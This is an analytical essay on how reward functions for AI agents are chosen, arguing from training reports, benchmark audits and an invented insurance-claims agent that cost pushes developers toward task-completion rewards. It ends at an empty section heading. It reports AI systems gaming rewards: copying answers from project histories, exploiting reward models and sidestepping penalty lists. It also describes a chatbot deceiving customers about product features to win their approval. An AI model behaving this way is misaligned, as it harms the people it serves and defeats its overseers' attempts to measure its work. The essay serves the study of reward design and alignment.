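# Economic pressure toward task-completion rewards in AI agent training

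## The choice of reward and the argument that economics decides it

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. Most are now built on large language models. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a grader (a program, another AI model or a person) scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward function is the rule that turns an attempt or its results into a score. A task-completion reward depends only on whether the task succeeded or a business measure rose, while a welfare-sensitive reward also depends on how the people affected fare. According to one argument, cost decides the choice between them, so competing companies will keep producing agents that give human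 welfare no weight of its own, even once they can train better ones.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning comes late in the making of a language-model agent. Pretraining comes first: the model learns to predict text, mostly written by people. Developers then usually fine-tune it on worked examples of the tasks they care about, and only after that does it learn from its own attempts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the loop. The model produces responses to a prompt, the reward function gives each response a number, and an algorithm shifts the model's internal parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. They write the quantity that training pushes up as

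U(π) = E[ r(x, y)/c − D(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses, x is a prompt, y is a response, and r is the reward. E is the average over prompts and responses. D measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning, and c sets the balance between reward and drift. The drift penalty keeps the model's language fluent and discourages reward hacking, in which the model scores well in a way its designers did not want.

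Not every developer keeps the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model built for agent work, describes a reasoning stage without it, because learning went faster that way. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

push on an attempt = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive push makes an attempt more likely next time, and a negative push makes it less likely. The formula uses only the attempt's score, so two attempts with the same score get the same push, even if they treated people differently.

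The model's starting point matters a good deal. In a toy experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without visible progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it, because it almost never produced the quotation and so was almost never rewarded. They also found that a reward with accurate partial credit can teach a model things it would practically never have done before. Pass-or-fail scoring mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining has already made fairly likely, so it is an open question how much of the concern for people found in human writing survives it.

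### Preferences and checkers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an established method, bases scores on human opinion. People compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and that model scores the agent's attempts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) credits the method with making models safer, more useful and better at following instructions. More recent gains in reasoning have often come from verifiable rewards, which are task-completion rewards that a program can check, for example by confirming that the answer to a sum is exactly right or that code passes its tests.

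Each source of reward suits different work. *RLAR* (2026) presents a system that automatically finds or builds a reward for each kind of task. It fetches a learned reward model for tasks that call for nuance, creativity or agreement with human values, and writes a short Python checking program for mathematics and programming. GLM-5's developers similarly say that rules are precise but apply only where someone can write them. Learned models that score outcomes apply more widely, they say, but an agent can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them.

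*GLM-5* describes training that uses both kinds of reward. The reasoning stage scores attempts pass or fail, and the agent stage relies on verifiable RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets where the agent practises and a grader checks its work. Over 10,000 of these environments are drawn from real software engineering. A later stage scores replies with a mix of rules and learned models, partly to make them empathetic and natural, which the paper calls "emotional intelligence". So at least one recent agent did not learn from task completion alone. But scoring an answer on whether it is correct or how much a grader likes it does not measure what happened afterwards to the person who received it.

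### Signals from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that preference-based scores limit an agent's performance. They call these scores "human prejudgement" because the expert judges an action before its consequences are known. An agent that learns from such scores cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton propose using "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals that arise from the environment. They think such signals are plentiful, and list profit, sales, income, costs, productivity, exam results, error rates, likes, visits, energy consumption, and measures of health and climate among them.

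Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards also includes hunger, pleasure and pain, so it would be unfair to call their proposal a plan for maximising revenue. They imagine a user reporting whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. They also suggest a reward that adapts to the user. If somebody asks to get fitter, the system combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, then adjusts the combination over time based on how satisfied the user reports being. They concede that long-running autonomous agents raise some safety risks, and that correcting the reward by trial and error does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

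Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, replied sharply in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He predicts that powerful agents trained as "The Era of Experience" suggests would show "callous indifference" to whether people live or die, and would cooperate only as long as it benefited them.

Byrnes offers two main reasons. First, understanding people is separate from caring about them. An agent that sees a man queueing for ice cream can learn what he wants and what queueing leads to, but this gives it no reason to want him to get the ice cream. Most humans do come to care in this way, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the human brain's reward system. Second, a measured signal never exactly matches what its designer intended. An agent rewarded for the user's step count can strap the tracker to a paint shaker.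 If the reward includes user feedback, the agent can earn reward by pressuring the user into giving positive feedback. He thinks a system that chooses flexibly among such signals is only choosing among bad options.

The callous default is the prediction that training an agent on task success alone makes it indifferent to the people its actions affect, though not cruel to them. Suppose an agent ranks its options by T + w·H, where T is task success, H is how well the people affected fare, and w is the weight that H receives for its own sake. A callous agent has w = 0. A caring agent has a positive w, and a malicious agent has a negative w and would give up some task success to hurt someone. The callous agent may still be courteous and helpful, because courtesy and help usually raise T. Its behaviour differs from a caring agent's only where the option that is best for the task is not the best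 for the people affected.

Byrnes's prediction is about a future type of agent that learns mainly by reward, not about today's language models. He thinks today's models take their habits mostly from human text, and that a chatbot seeming kind is some evidence that it is kind, although he sees small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour where developers train for performance. He argues from how the algorithms work and uses past reward hacking as supporting examples. No experiment has tested his argument on the agents he has in mind, because they do not exist yet. Extending it to language-model agents in offices would require separate evidence.

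### An insurer's claims agent

In an invented example, whose figures are all illustrative, an insurer trains an agent to handle household claims. The agent reads the file, compares it with the policy, asks for documents if it chooses to, decides the claim, writes the letter and closes the file. It scores 1 if it closes the file correctly within a day and 0 otherwise. A file is closed correctly if the decision fits the policy and the documents on file at closing. The insurer keeps no record of what happens to claimants, such as whether a family with a flooded kitchen had to borrow money or whether someone gave up on a valid claim.

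Real systems for office work look much like this. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an environment for agents that operate Atlassian's workplace software, in which a program computes every reward in under a second from the log of the agent's actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches the training of an office assistant in a simulated workplace, where each synthetic user has a mailbox of over 500 emails and each instruction ("move these emails to that folder") comes with a function that verifies the result. Smaller scores guide the agent along the way, with 0.05 for a successful call to another program and minus 0.10 for repeating an action. The agent also gets 0.05 for asking a question when the instruction is truly ambiguous, but this rewards consideration only for the person giving the instruction.

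Suppose the agent attempts one storm-damage claim with a missing receipt 32 times. In 12 attempts it refuses at once for lack of evidence, as the policy allows, and scores 1. In the other 20 it writes to the claimant and waits. The claimant replies in time and is paid in 12 of these, which also score 1, and replies too late in the other eight, which score 0. The average score is 24/32, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so by the formula above each success gets a push of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The average push is therefore about +0.58 for refusing at once and (12 × 0.58 − 8 × 1.73)/20, or about −0.35, for writing to the claimant.

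Training on this file makes the agent refuse claims more often and write to claimants less often. The reward function doesn't penalise claimants, and nobody at the insurer wished them ill. An insurer that noticed the pattern could fix this case by not counting the time spent waiting for a reply to a letter. But the score still wouldn't measure how claimants are treated, so training would reinforce the next shortcut that harms them in the same way.

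### The argument in five premises

Why would the insurer, or the company that builds agents for insurers, settle for such a reward? The economic argument runs as follows.

1. Task-completion rewards are much cheaper to score than rewards that register how people fare.
2. An agent trained only on task-completion rewards ends up indifferent to human welfare.
3. Training with a welfare-sensitive reward costs more overall, whether in money, in time or in task performance.
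4. Customers do not cover that extra cost.
5. Rivals punish any developer who pays it anyway, by undercutting its prices or getting to market first.

Therefore the callous default is likely, even when developers have alternatives.

Premise 1 concerns the price of a score, while premise 3 concerns the price of the finished agent. A cheap welfare score could still make the agent expensive if it slowed the agent's work, and the price of each score might matter little if developers needed only a few.

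Premise 1 should be read as a comparison, because scoring task success is not always cheap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, finds that on long tasks, checking what the agent did is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability. An agent's summary can differ from what actually ran, and a reward computed from that summary then credits work that never happened. The claims agent could likewise write "documents checked" in a file it had not opened. The insurer can at least audit the file, but it would have to collect new information to learn how the claimant was doing three months later.

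Because premise 2 says "only", it does not literally apply to developers who mix rewards, as GLM-5's developers did. Whether its point still applies to them depends on whether the added rewards reflect how people fare.

Premises 4 and 5 are the economic part of the argument. If insurers or their policyholders would pay extra for an agent that looks after claimants, the market would fund the better reward on its own. If they would not, a developer with high margins could still pay for it itself, unless competition removed those margins.

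The argument depends on all five premises, and each is a matter of degree. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true would then be about one third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even if a premise were false, agents might still be indifferent to people for some other reason.

### Ignorance as a rival explanation

Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write the right reward function. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), which he wrote for a general audience, compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first looks sensible and the second looks dangerous, but in practice they are the same, because trainers can only penalise lies that someone catches. He adds that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should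 be and the rest on how to maximise it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If someone published a working welfare-sensitive reward tomorrow, and ignorance had been the obstacle, developers could then train agents that care about people, and the main difficulty would be over. If the obstacle was cost, developers would mostly not use the reward. The predictions also differ for an insurer with no competitors and unlimited money. The economic argument gives no reason to expect such an insurer to build callous agents, but on Byrnes's view it would still build them because it would not know how to do better.

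In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes warns that a sound technical plan could still fail through neglect, faulty implementation or "competitive races-to-the-bottom". But he treats these as further dangers that matter once a plan exists, and he thinks none does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), on artificial superintelligence, he describes a larger and less pessimistic group, in what he admits is a caricature. People in this group do not expect ruthless AI by default. They consider it at most as an odd hypothetical, or as the result of a race to the bottom, gross carelessness or bad actors. The economic argument is closer to their view, although it implies that such a race is considerably more likely than they seem to think.

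Money does matter in Byrnes's account, because it explains why companies build such agents at all. He asks his audience to imagine unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour, and he notes that the missing plan will not stop anyone from making powerful agents that earn a great deal. If he is right, sales alone give companies little reason to look for the plan, and some of the ignorance may have an economic cause. Byrnes does not draw this last inference himself.

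The disagreement also limits where the economic argument can apply. The argument's conclusion is about agents that turn out callous "even when developers have alternatives", but Byrnes denies that developers have any for the future agents that worry him. He would also count a reward based on heart rate or reported satisfaction as a failure, since an agent could learn to produce the reading without caring about the person. The cost of a better reward for those agents doesn't matter until somebody invents one. Language-model agents start from human text, and developers already train them with several kinds of reward at once. Developers have more options for these agents, so the cost of choosing a different reward is a practical question now.

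## What makes a reward cheap and convenient

Premise 1 of the economic argument is about the price of a score, but developers also care about how convenient the score is to use. An insurer can get its profit figure from the company accounts for almost nothing, but profit would be an awkward signal for training a claims agent. A good set of software tests can take several rounds of expert work to build, yet such tests are among the rewards developers find most convenient. Whether premise 1 holds depends partly on which of these costs one counts.

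### Five properties

The convenience of a reward depends on five properties. Price per score is what a developer pays to score one more attempt, excluding the cost of building the grader. Delay is the time between the end of an attempt and its score. Consistency means that the same behaviour always gets the same score. Resistance to reward hacking is how hard it is to score well without doing what the designers wanted. The last property is how easily a manager or buyer can see from the scores that the agent has improved.

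Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of the two standard program checks. In an exact-answer check, the model adds up the prime numbers below 20 and puts the result in a marked box. A program extracts the result and compares it with 77. In a unit test, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and a program checks that the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if every result is right and 0 otherwise, although some developers give partial credit. Lambert contrasts both checks with a request to explain opportunity cost. There is no definitive answer against which to check the explanation's clarity and helpfulness, so the score has to come from learned preferences.

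Rough ratings for four kinds of reward look like this:

| | Unit test | Exact-answer check | Profit | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per score | Very low | Almost zero | Almost zero once the accounts exist | High |
| Delay | Seconds to minutes, sometimes longer | Under a second | Months | Minutes to days |
| Consistency | High | Very high | Low | Medium |
| Resistance to reward hacking | Medium | Fairly high | Low, since many unwanted actions raise it | Low to medium, since raters can be flattered or misled |
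| Ease of showing progress | High | High | High for a company, low for one agent | Medium |

Silver and Sutton are right that the world produces many numbers like profit, but a measurable number can still be a very inconvenient reward. A claimant whom an insurer's agent treated badly may not leave until the policy comes up for renewal. By then, a storm or a rise in builders' prices will have moved the insurer's profit far more than any letter the agent wrote.

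Suppose helpful letters raise average profit by $20 a claim because more customers renew, and profit varies between claims with a standard deviation of $2,000. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the insurer needs 8 × (2,000/20)², or 80,000, claims handled with helpful letters and another 80,000 handled without them, all to test one habit. The usual training method also depends on comparing several attempts at the same task, and the insurer can't settle the same family's claim in 16 different ways to find out which is the most profitable.

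### Why training needs so many scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives enough detail to count the scores in one large training run. The run produced R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Each step of the run went as follows.

1. The training software picks 32 questions.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each. An answer can run to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), and later in the run to 65,536.
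3. A program scores all 512 answers.
4. The software compares the 16 answers to each question with one another, using the formula given earlier for GLM-5.
5. The software adjusts the model accordingly, and the adjusted model starts on new questions.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which makes about 5.3 million scored answers.

Training needs so many attempts because each score carries very little information. One number covers thousands of words of reasoning and doesn't identify the sentence that led to the right answer. Useful habits turn up more often in successes than in failures only over many attempts.

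Many groups also contribute nothing to training because all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed, so each score equals the group average. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has only about a 28 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁶). With 64 attempts, the chance is about 73 percent. For a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people who build or buy training tasks. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

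Scores also go out of date, because each time training changes the model, its old answers no longer represent what it does and its new ones have to be scored. Lambert writes that this sort of training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples goes over its data once or twice. Human raters have to be paid for every round of scoring, while a stored correct answer such as 77 can be reused for free.

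### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report Lambert co-wrote on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The recipe keeps the algorithm used for learning from human feedback but replaces the learned reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts covered school mathematics, harder mathematics and instructions with a condition that a program can check, such as a length limit.

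The gains were narrow. On a test of school mathematics, the smaller of the two main models rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Its average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5, and the larger model's fell from 89.0 to 88.3. Drops that small may be chance, but nothing in the reward would have prevented them. The Tülu researchers also tried adding a learned reward model's score to the program's result. Using the program alone worked better on school mathematics, and the combination made the average results noisier. They advised against using the reward model's scores.

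DeepSeek came to the same view for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to close the gaps also takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. In an example from an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell.

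In the Tülu project, training the smaller reward model took 9 hours on 8 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and the reinforcement learning of the smaller model took 65 hours on the same number. A learned reward model can therefore cost much less than the training run that uses it, although DeepSeek's was as large as R1 itself and must have cost far more than Tülu's. Exploitation seems to have been a more important reason for DeepSeek than cost.

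DeepSeek also used learned rewards. R1, its model for general use, went through a second stage of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because using them for longer might have led to reward hacking. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. The "human preferences" in this data came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times. The harmlessness model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

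DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which users like but which has no bearing on correctness. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, so the developers scored R1 on the proportion of words in the right language. A program can count words, so the score cost almost nothing to compute. In a trial on a smaller model, the reward slightly lowered coding results, but the developers kept it because it made the output more readable, which benefits paying users.

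The time it takes to compute a reward also affected what the model learned. *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and that R1 was consequently not much better at this work than its predecessor. Software engineering is commercially valuable and a program can check the results, but a wait that was long only by the standards of a training run still deterred the developers. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, and for science they used multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade quickly.

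Practice has become more mixed since both reports. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that the verifier is typically a set of rules but can also be a model, such as one that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. It still places the method's success in mathematics and coding rather than in tasks that are hard to verify. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that developers often combine several rewards, such as one for correctness, one for citing enough evidence and one for refusing when appropriate. The GLM-5 report likewise describes a mix of rules and learned models. Less is public about the largest American developers, who buy much of their training material in a market that Barber and Denain describe as largely closed to outsiders.

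### The market for RL environments

An RL environment for office work is usually a copy of some software with a set of tasks attached. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent must build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In other tasks, a language model grades the attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The sellers include older data companies, such as Surge and Mercor, and specialised start-ups. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted more than 35 of these start-ups. The buyers are the leading AI labs and younger ones such as Cursor, although one founder told Barber and Denain that labs have recently been building substantially more of their environments themselves.

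Several interviewees put the price of a task, which includes a prompt and its grader, at roughly $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The environment costs extra. SemiAnalysis says that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT Agent. According to one interviewee, a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as a shared one.

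Spending on training environments is large but still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Leading developers can evidently afford expensive graders when they expect the result to sell.

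Demand began with mathematics and coding. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might now be shrinking, and a founder remarked separately that these tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other skills. Coding remains a major source of demand. The growth is in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record, and the insurer's claims agent would belong here. One founder expected this area to "explode" and explained that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This is the closest the interviews come to stating the economic argument directly, but the founder is a seller describing customers, and nobody Barber and Denain quote mentions the people such work affects.

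The word "quantifiable" also points to the fifth property, ease of showing progress. DeepSeek could report an easily understood result: R1-Zero's score on a well-known American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Lambert thinks rewards of this kind often suit developers' goals better than ordinary fine-tuning does, because they focus on performance rather than behaviour. A manager at an insurer can show on a slide that the share of files closed correctly rose from 75 to 90 percent. It is harder to show that claimants felt less abandoned, and a buyer comparing two vendors has no common scale for that.

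### When the checker is wrong

The figures so far are based on the assumption that the checker works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used checkers in the field. It consists of 500 real software faults, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently examine each of 1,699 problems from an older collection and discarding the bad ones. For the new audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models could not solve consistently in 64 tries.

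OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it reviewed. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the rate over the whole set is probably lower. But the 82 flawed problems it found are already 16 percent of the full set of 500.

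OpenAI then recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Reviews by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them as broken, while software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. The engineers also found that in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, the main problem was tests that covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

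These collections are used to test models rather than train them, but developers build many training tasks in the same way, from a software project and a set of failing tests. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a repair and eight are correct, but only four of those use the function name that the tests call. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the four passing attempts score about +1.73 and the other 12 about −0.58. Training on these scores therefore discourages four correct repairs as strongly as the eight broken ones. Tests that cover too little cause the opposite error and reward unfinished work.

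Agents also find ways around tests that are otherwise sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe models doing the same in training. They named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in an environment, even though models' behavior had improved over the past year. Designers mostly achieve this robustness by trial and error, and one founder said "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking."

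A wrong answer is less likely to pass an exact-answer check, but the check doesn't assess how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested whether models' written reasoning on puzzles influenced their answers, and whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy without reliably improving either quality. When the researchers added rewards for both, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed as high as before. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* lists other side effects that have accompanied gains in accuracy, including models becoming less willing to decline questions and worse at judging how confident they should be. A claims agent with both problems would decide doubtful claims too readily.

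Automatic checking also requires expensive human judgement, but much of it happens when the checker is built. The original selection for SWE-bench Verified and the two later audits together took more than 7,300 expert reviews (1,699 × 3 + 138 × 6 + 286 × 5), and the results were still unsatisfactory. Once the experts finish, however, the program can score millions of attempts without them.

### One million scored claims

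Suppose training the insurer's agent requires one million scored attempts at handling claims. The prices below are illustrative.

| Source of the score | Price per score | One million scores | Wait for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | $0.001 | $1,000 | Under a second |
| AI grader | $0.02 | $20,000 | Seconds |
| Human rater | $5 | $5 million | Minutes to days |
| Follow-up of the claimant after 90 days | $20 | $20 million | Three months |

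The follow-up costs 20,000 times as much as the program. That ratio supports premise 1 but doesn't settle it, because the cost of training also matters. DeepSeek put the cost of the R1-Zero run at $202,000, or just under 4 cents for each of its 5.3 million answers, assuming each processor rented for $2 an hour. At the illustrative prices, a program would have added about $5,300 to that bill and an AI grader about $106,000. Human raters would have added $26.6 million, about 130 times the cost of the run, which made it impractical to have people score every attempt in training of that kind.

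Agents that work through long tasks use far more computing per attempt, so grading makes up a smaller share of the cost. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a single attempt will soon use half a million tokens, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. With 64 attempts each time a task is used and five uses per task, the total is $2,400 per task. Mechanize sells such tasks and wants its customers to buy good ones, and a developer with its own processors would probably pay less per token. Mechanize also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, whose report gives 16, which would reduce the total to $600. Still, if an attempt costs about $7.50, a $5 human rating adds two thirds to the cost, while a 2-cent AI grader adds almost nothing.

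The tasks also cost money. If the developer uses each task for 64 attempts in each of five runs, a million attempts require 3,125 tasks. At $1,000 each, near the middle of the market range, they cost about $3.1 million. The developer needs to spend most of this whichever reward it uses, because the price covers the setting and the instructions as well as the grader. Adding the $3.1 million to every row brings the program to about $3.1 million and the follow-up to about $23.1 million, so the ratio falls from 20,000 to about seven. An insurer with an archive of old claims might get its tasks for less, which would make the ratio higher.

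The delay is much harder to reduce than the price. Each batch of scores takes three months to arrive, and the method described above adjusts the model after every batch. A million attempts in batches of 512 make 1,953 steps, so at 90 days a step the training would last about 480 years. The insurer could instead use ten batches of 100,000 and finish in two and a half years, but its competitors would have replaced their agents more than once by then. Every attempt would also have to involve a real claimant, because the insurer has to ask the claimant how the repairs went. A real claimant gets only one decision, so the insurer couldn't compare 16 attempts at the same claim.

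A more sensible option is for the insurer to follow up 10,000 real claimants once, for $200,000, and train a model to predict from the file how a claimant will be doing after three months. That model could then score the million simulated attempts for another $20,000, the same price as an AI grader. The total of $220,000 is 220 times the program's $1,000, but it is only about 7 percent of what the tasks cost, and the insurer waits 90 days only once. DeepSeek took the same approach with its reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a limited set of judgements to score a much larger number of answers.

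Premise 1 is true of directly measuring how people fare after every attempt, where the delay is a bigger obstacle than the money. It is much weaker for a model trained to predict how they fare, which a developer that already pays for environments could easily afford. But an agent trained against such a model for long enough may learn to produce files for which the model predicts satisfied claimants, regardless of how the family with the flooded kitchen fared. DeepSeek limited its own learned rewards to a few hundred steps because of this weakness.

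## What a welfare-sensitive reward would measure

An insurer that trains a model to predict how claimants will be doing after three months has to decide what counts as doing well. It could mean having a repaired kitchen, staying out of debt, feeling fairly treated or knowing the truth about the claim. No instrument measures welfare directly, so every welfare-sensitive reward relies on a proxy that a program, a model or a person can observe. These proxies differ in what they measure, how much they cost to collect, and how an agent can score well on them without helping anyone.

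### Mentioning welfare and caring about it

The callous agent described earlier ranks its options by T + w·H with w = 0, where T is task success and H is how well the people affected fare. That formula describes the agent's aims. A developer controls only the reward, which might be

R = T + k·M

where M is a measurement meant to follow H, and k is its weight. A positive k doesn't guarantee a positive w. As long as M follows H, an agent that wants claimants to do well and an agent that wants M to be high earn the same scores, so the scores give training no way to favour one over the other. The two behave differently once there is a way to raise M alone.

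A learner's aims can also differ from the reward that trained it in ways most people would welcome. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would respond to it strongly. He calls this kind of difference goal misgeneralization. An agent could likewise end up caring more about welfare than its reward requires, but a developer couldn't count on it.

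The weight k also has to be large enough to change which action scores higher. In the earlier storm-damage example, refusing at once scored 1 on average and writing to the claimant scored 0.6. If the welfare term favoured writing by 0.2, refusing would still score higher, and training would continue to reinforce it. The term has to favour writing by more than 0.4 for training to reinforce writing instead.

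### Penalties for listed harms

The simplest candidate is a list of forbidden acts. A program or a grader checks each attempt against the list and subtracts a fixed amount for every match. Suppose the insurer subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent refuses a claim without first asking for the missing document. Refusals now score 0.5, and writing still averages 0.6. The same formula as before gives an average push of about −0.16 for refusing and +0.10 for writing. A program can check this in the agent's log, so the penalty adds almost no cost.

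The agent can then ask for the receipt and refuse the claim an hour later, before anyone could reply. The log contains a request, so no penalty applies and the file scores 1. If the insurer adds a minimum wait, the agent might send the request to an old address. Byrnes points to a 2016 essay whose title, "Nearest unblocked strategy", describes this pattern. Each new ban moves the agent to the closest option that the list omits. Lists work for harms that are easy to name and check, such as sending a claimant's medical record to the wrong person, but not for harms that nobody thought of.

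### Approval on the spot

Asking people whether they like what the agent did covers harms that no list contains, but human ratings cost much more. People also usually give these ratings before they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training relies on such early ratings.

Their main experiment simulated a shop. A chatbot advised a customer who wanted, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and there were three products to choose from, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table of features, but the customer had to ask. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as follows:

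- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $1,200 when a suitable set cost $900 would get 0.75. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

When the simulated customers gave their ratings right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while their true utility fell, eventually below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

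The researchers trace the failure to whose beliefs determine the score. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

approval now = average of U(s), with s drawn from b(s | z)

approval in hindsight = average of U(s), with s drawn from P(s)

Here, s is the state of the world, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution, and U(s) is the customer's expected utility in that state. The customer's beliefs, b, depend on z, the customer's state of mind after the conversation. The chatbot can influence z. P is a prediction by a simulator that has not read the conversation.

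Suppose a chatbot falsely convinces a customer that the cheapest TV is 90 percent likely to have 8K resolution. If the customer rates the purchase 1 with 8K and −1 without it, their expected approval when they buy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. It falls to −1 when they find out the TV lacks 8K. An honest chatbot leads the customer to buy nothing, which scores 0 both times, so it earns the higher reward only if approval is measured in hindsight.

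A claims agent could also send a message such as "Your claim is in good hands," which would please the customer on the day it arrives even if the insurer never paid.

### AI graders with written principles

An AI grader's written standards can be a short rubric or a long document, such as the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that rewards for language models draw on specifications or Anthropic's constitution, which another language model interprets. A comment is weak evidence of how any particular company trains its models. But the reports on GLM-5 and DeepSeek-R1 document learned scores for qualities such as empathy, helpfulness and harmlessness, so the general method is in use.

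For the claims agent, a rubric might give a letter a quarter of a point each for naming the missing document, setting a date for the reply, explaining how to appeal and using plain language. At the earlier illustrative price of 2 cents a score, this costs far less than a human rater. However, a letter can meet all four criteria and still refuse a valid claim. Replacing the rubric with a broad principle, such as "act in the claimant's interest", would cover many more harms, but the grader would have to judge what that interest is, and much of its information would come from text the agent wrote.

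The shop experiment is direct evidence about this weakness, because the judge that approved of the misleading chatbot was an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B. Liang and colleagues used it as a stand-in for people, noting that earlier research found AI and human feedback produce similar results. The judge was about ten times the size of the chatbots and still preferred conversations that left customers worse off. It was playing a customer and had no written constitution to apply, so a grader told to look for deception might do better. But even with those instructions, a grader that can't see the table of features can't tell that the 8K claim is false.

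### Judging after the outcome

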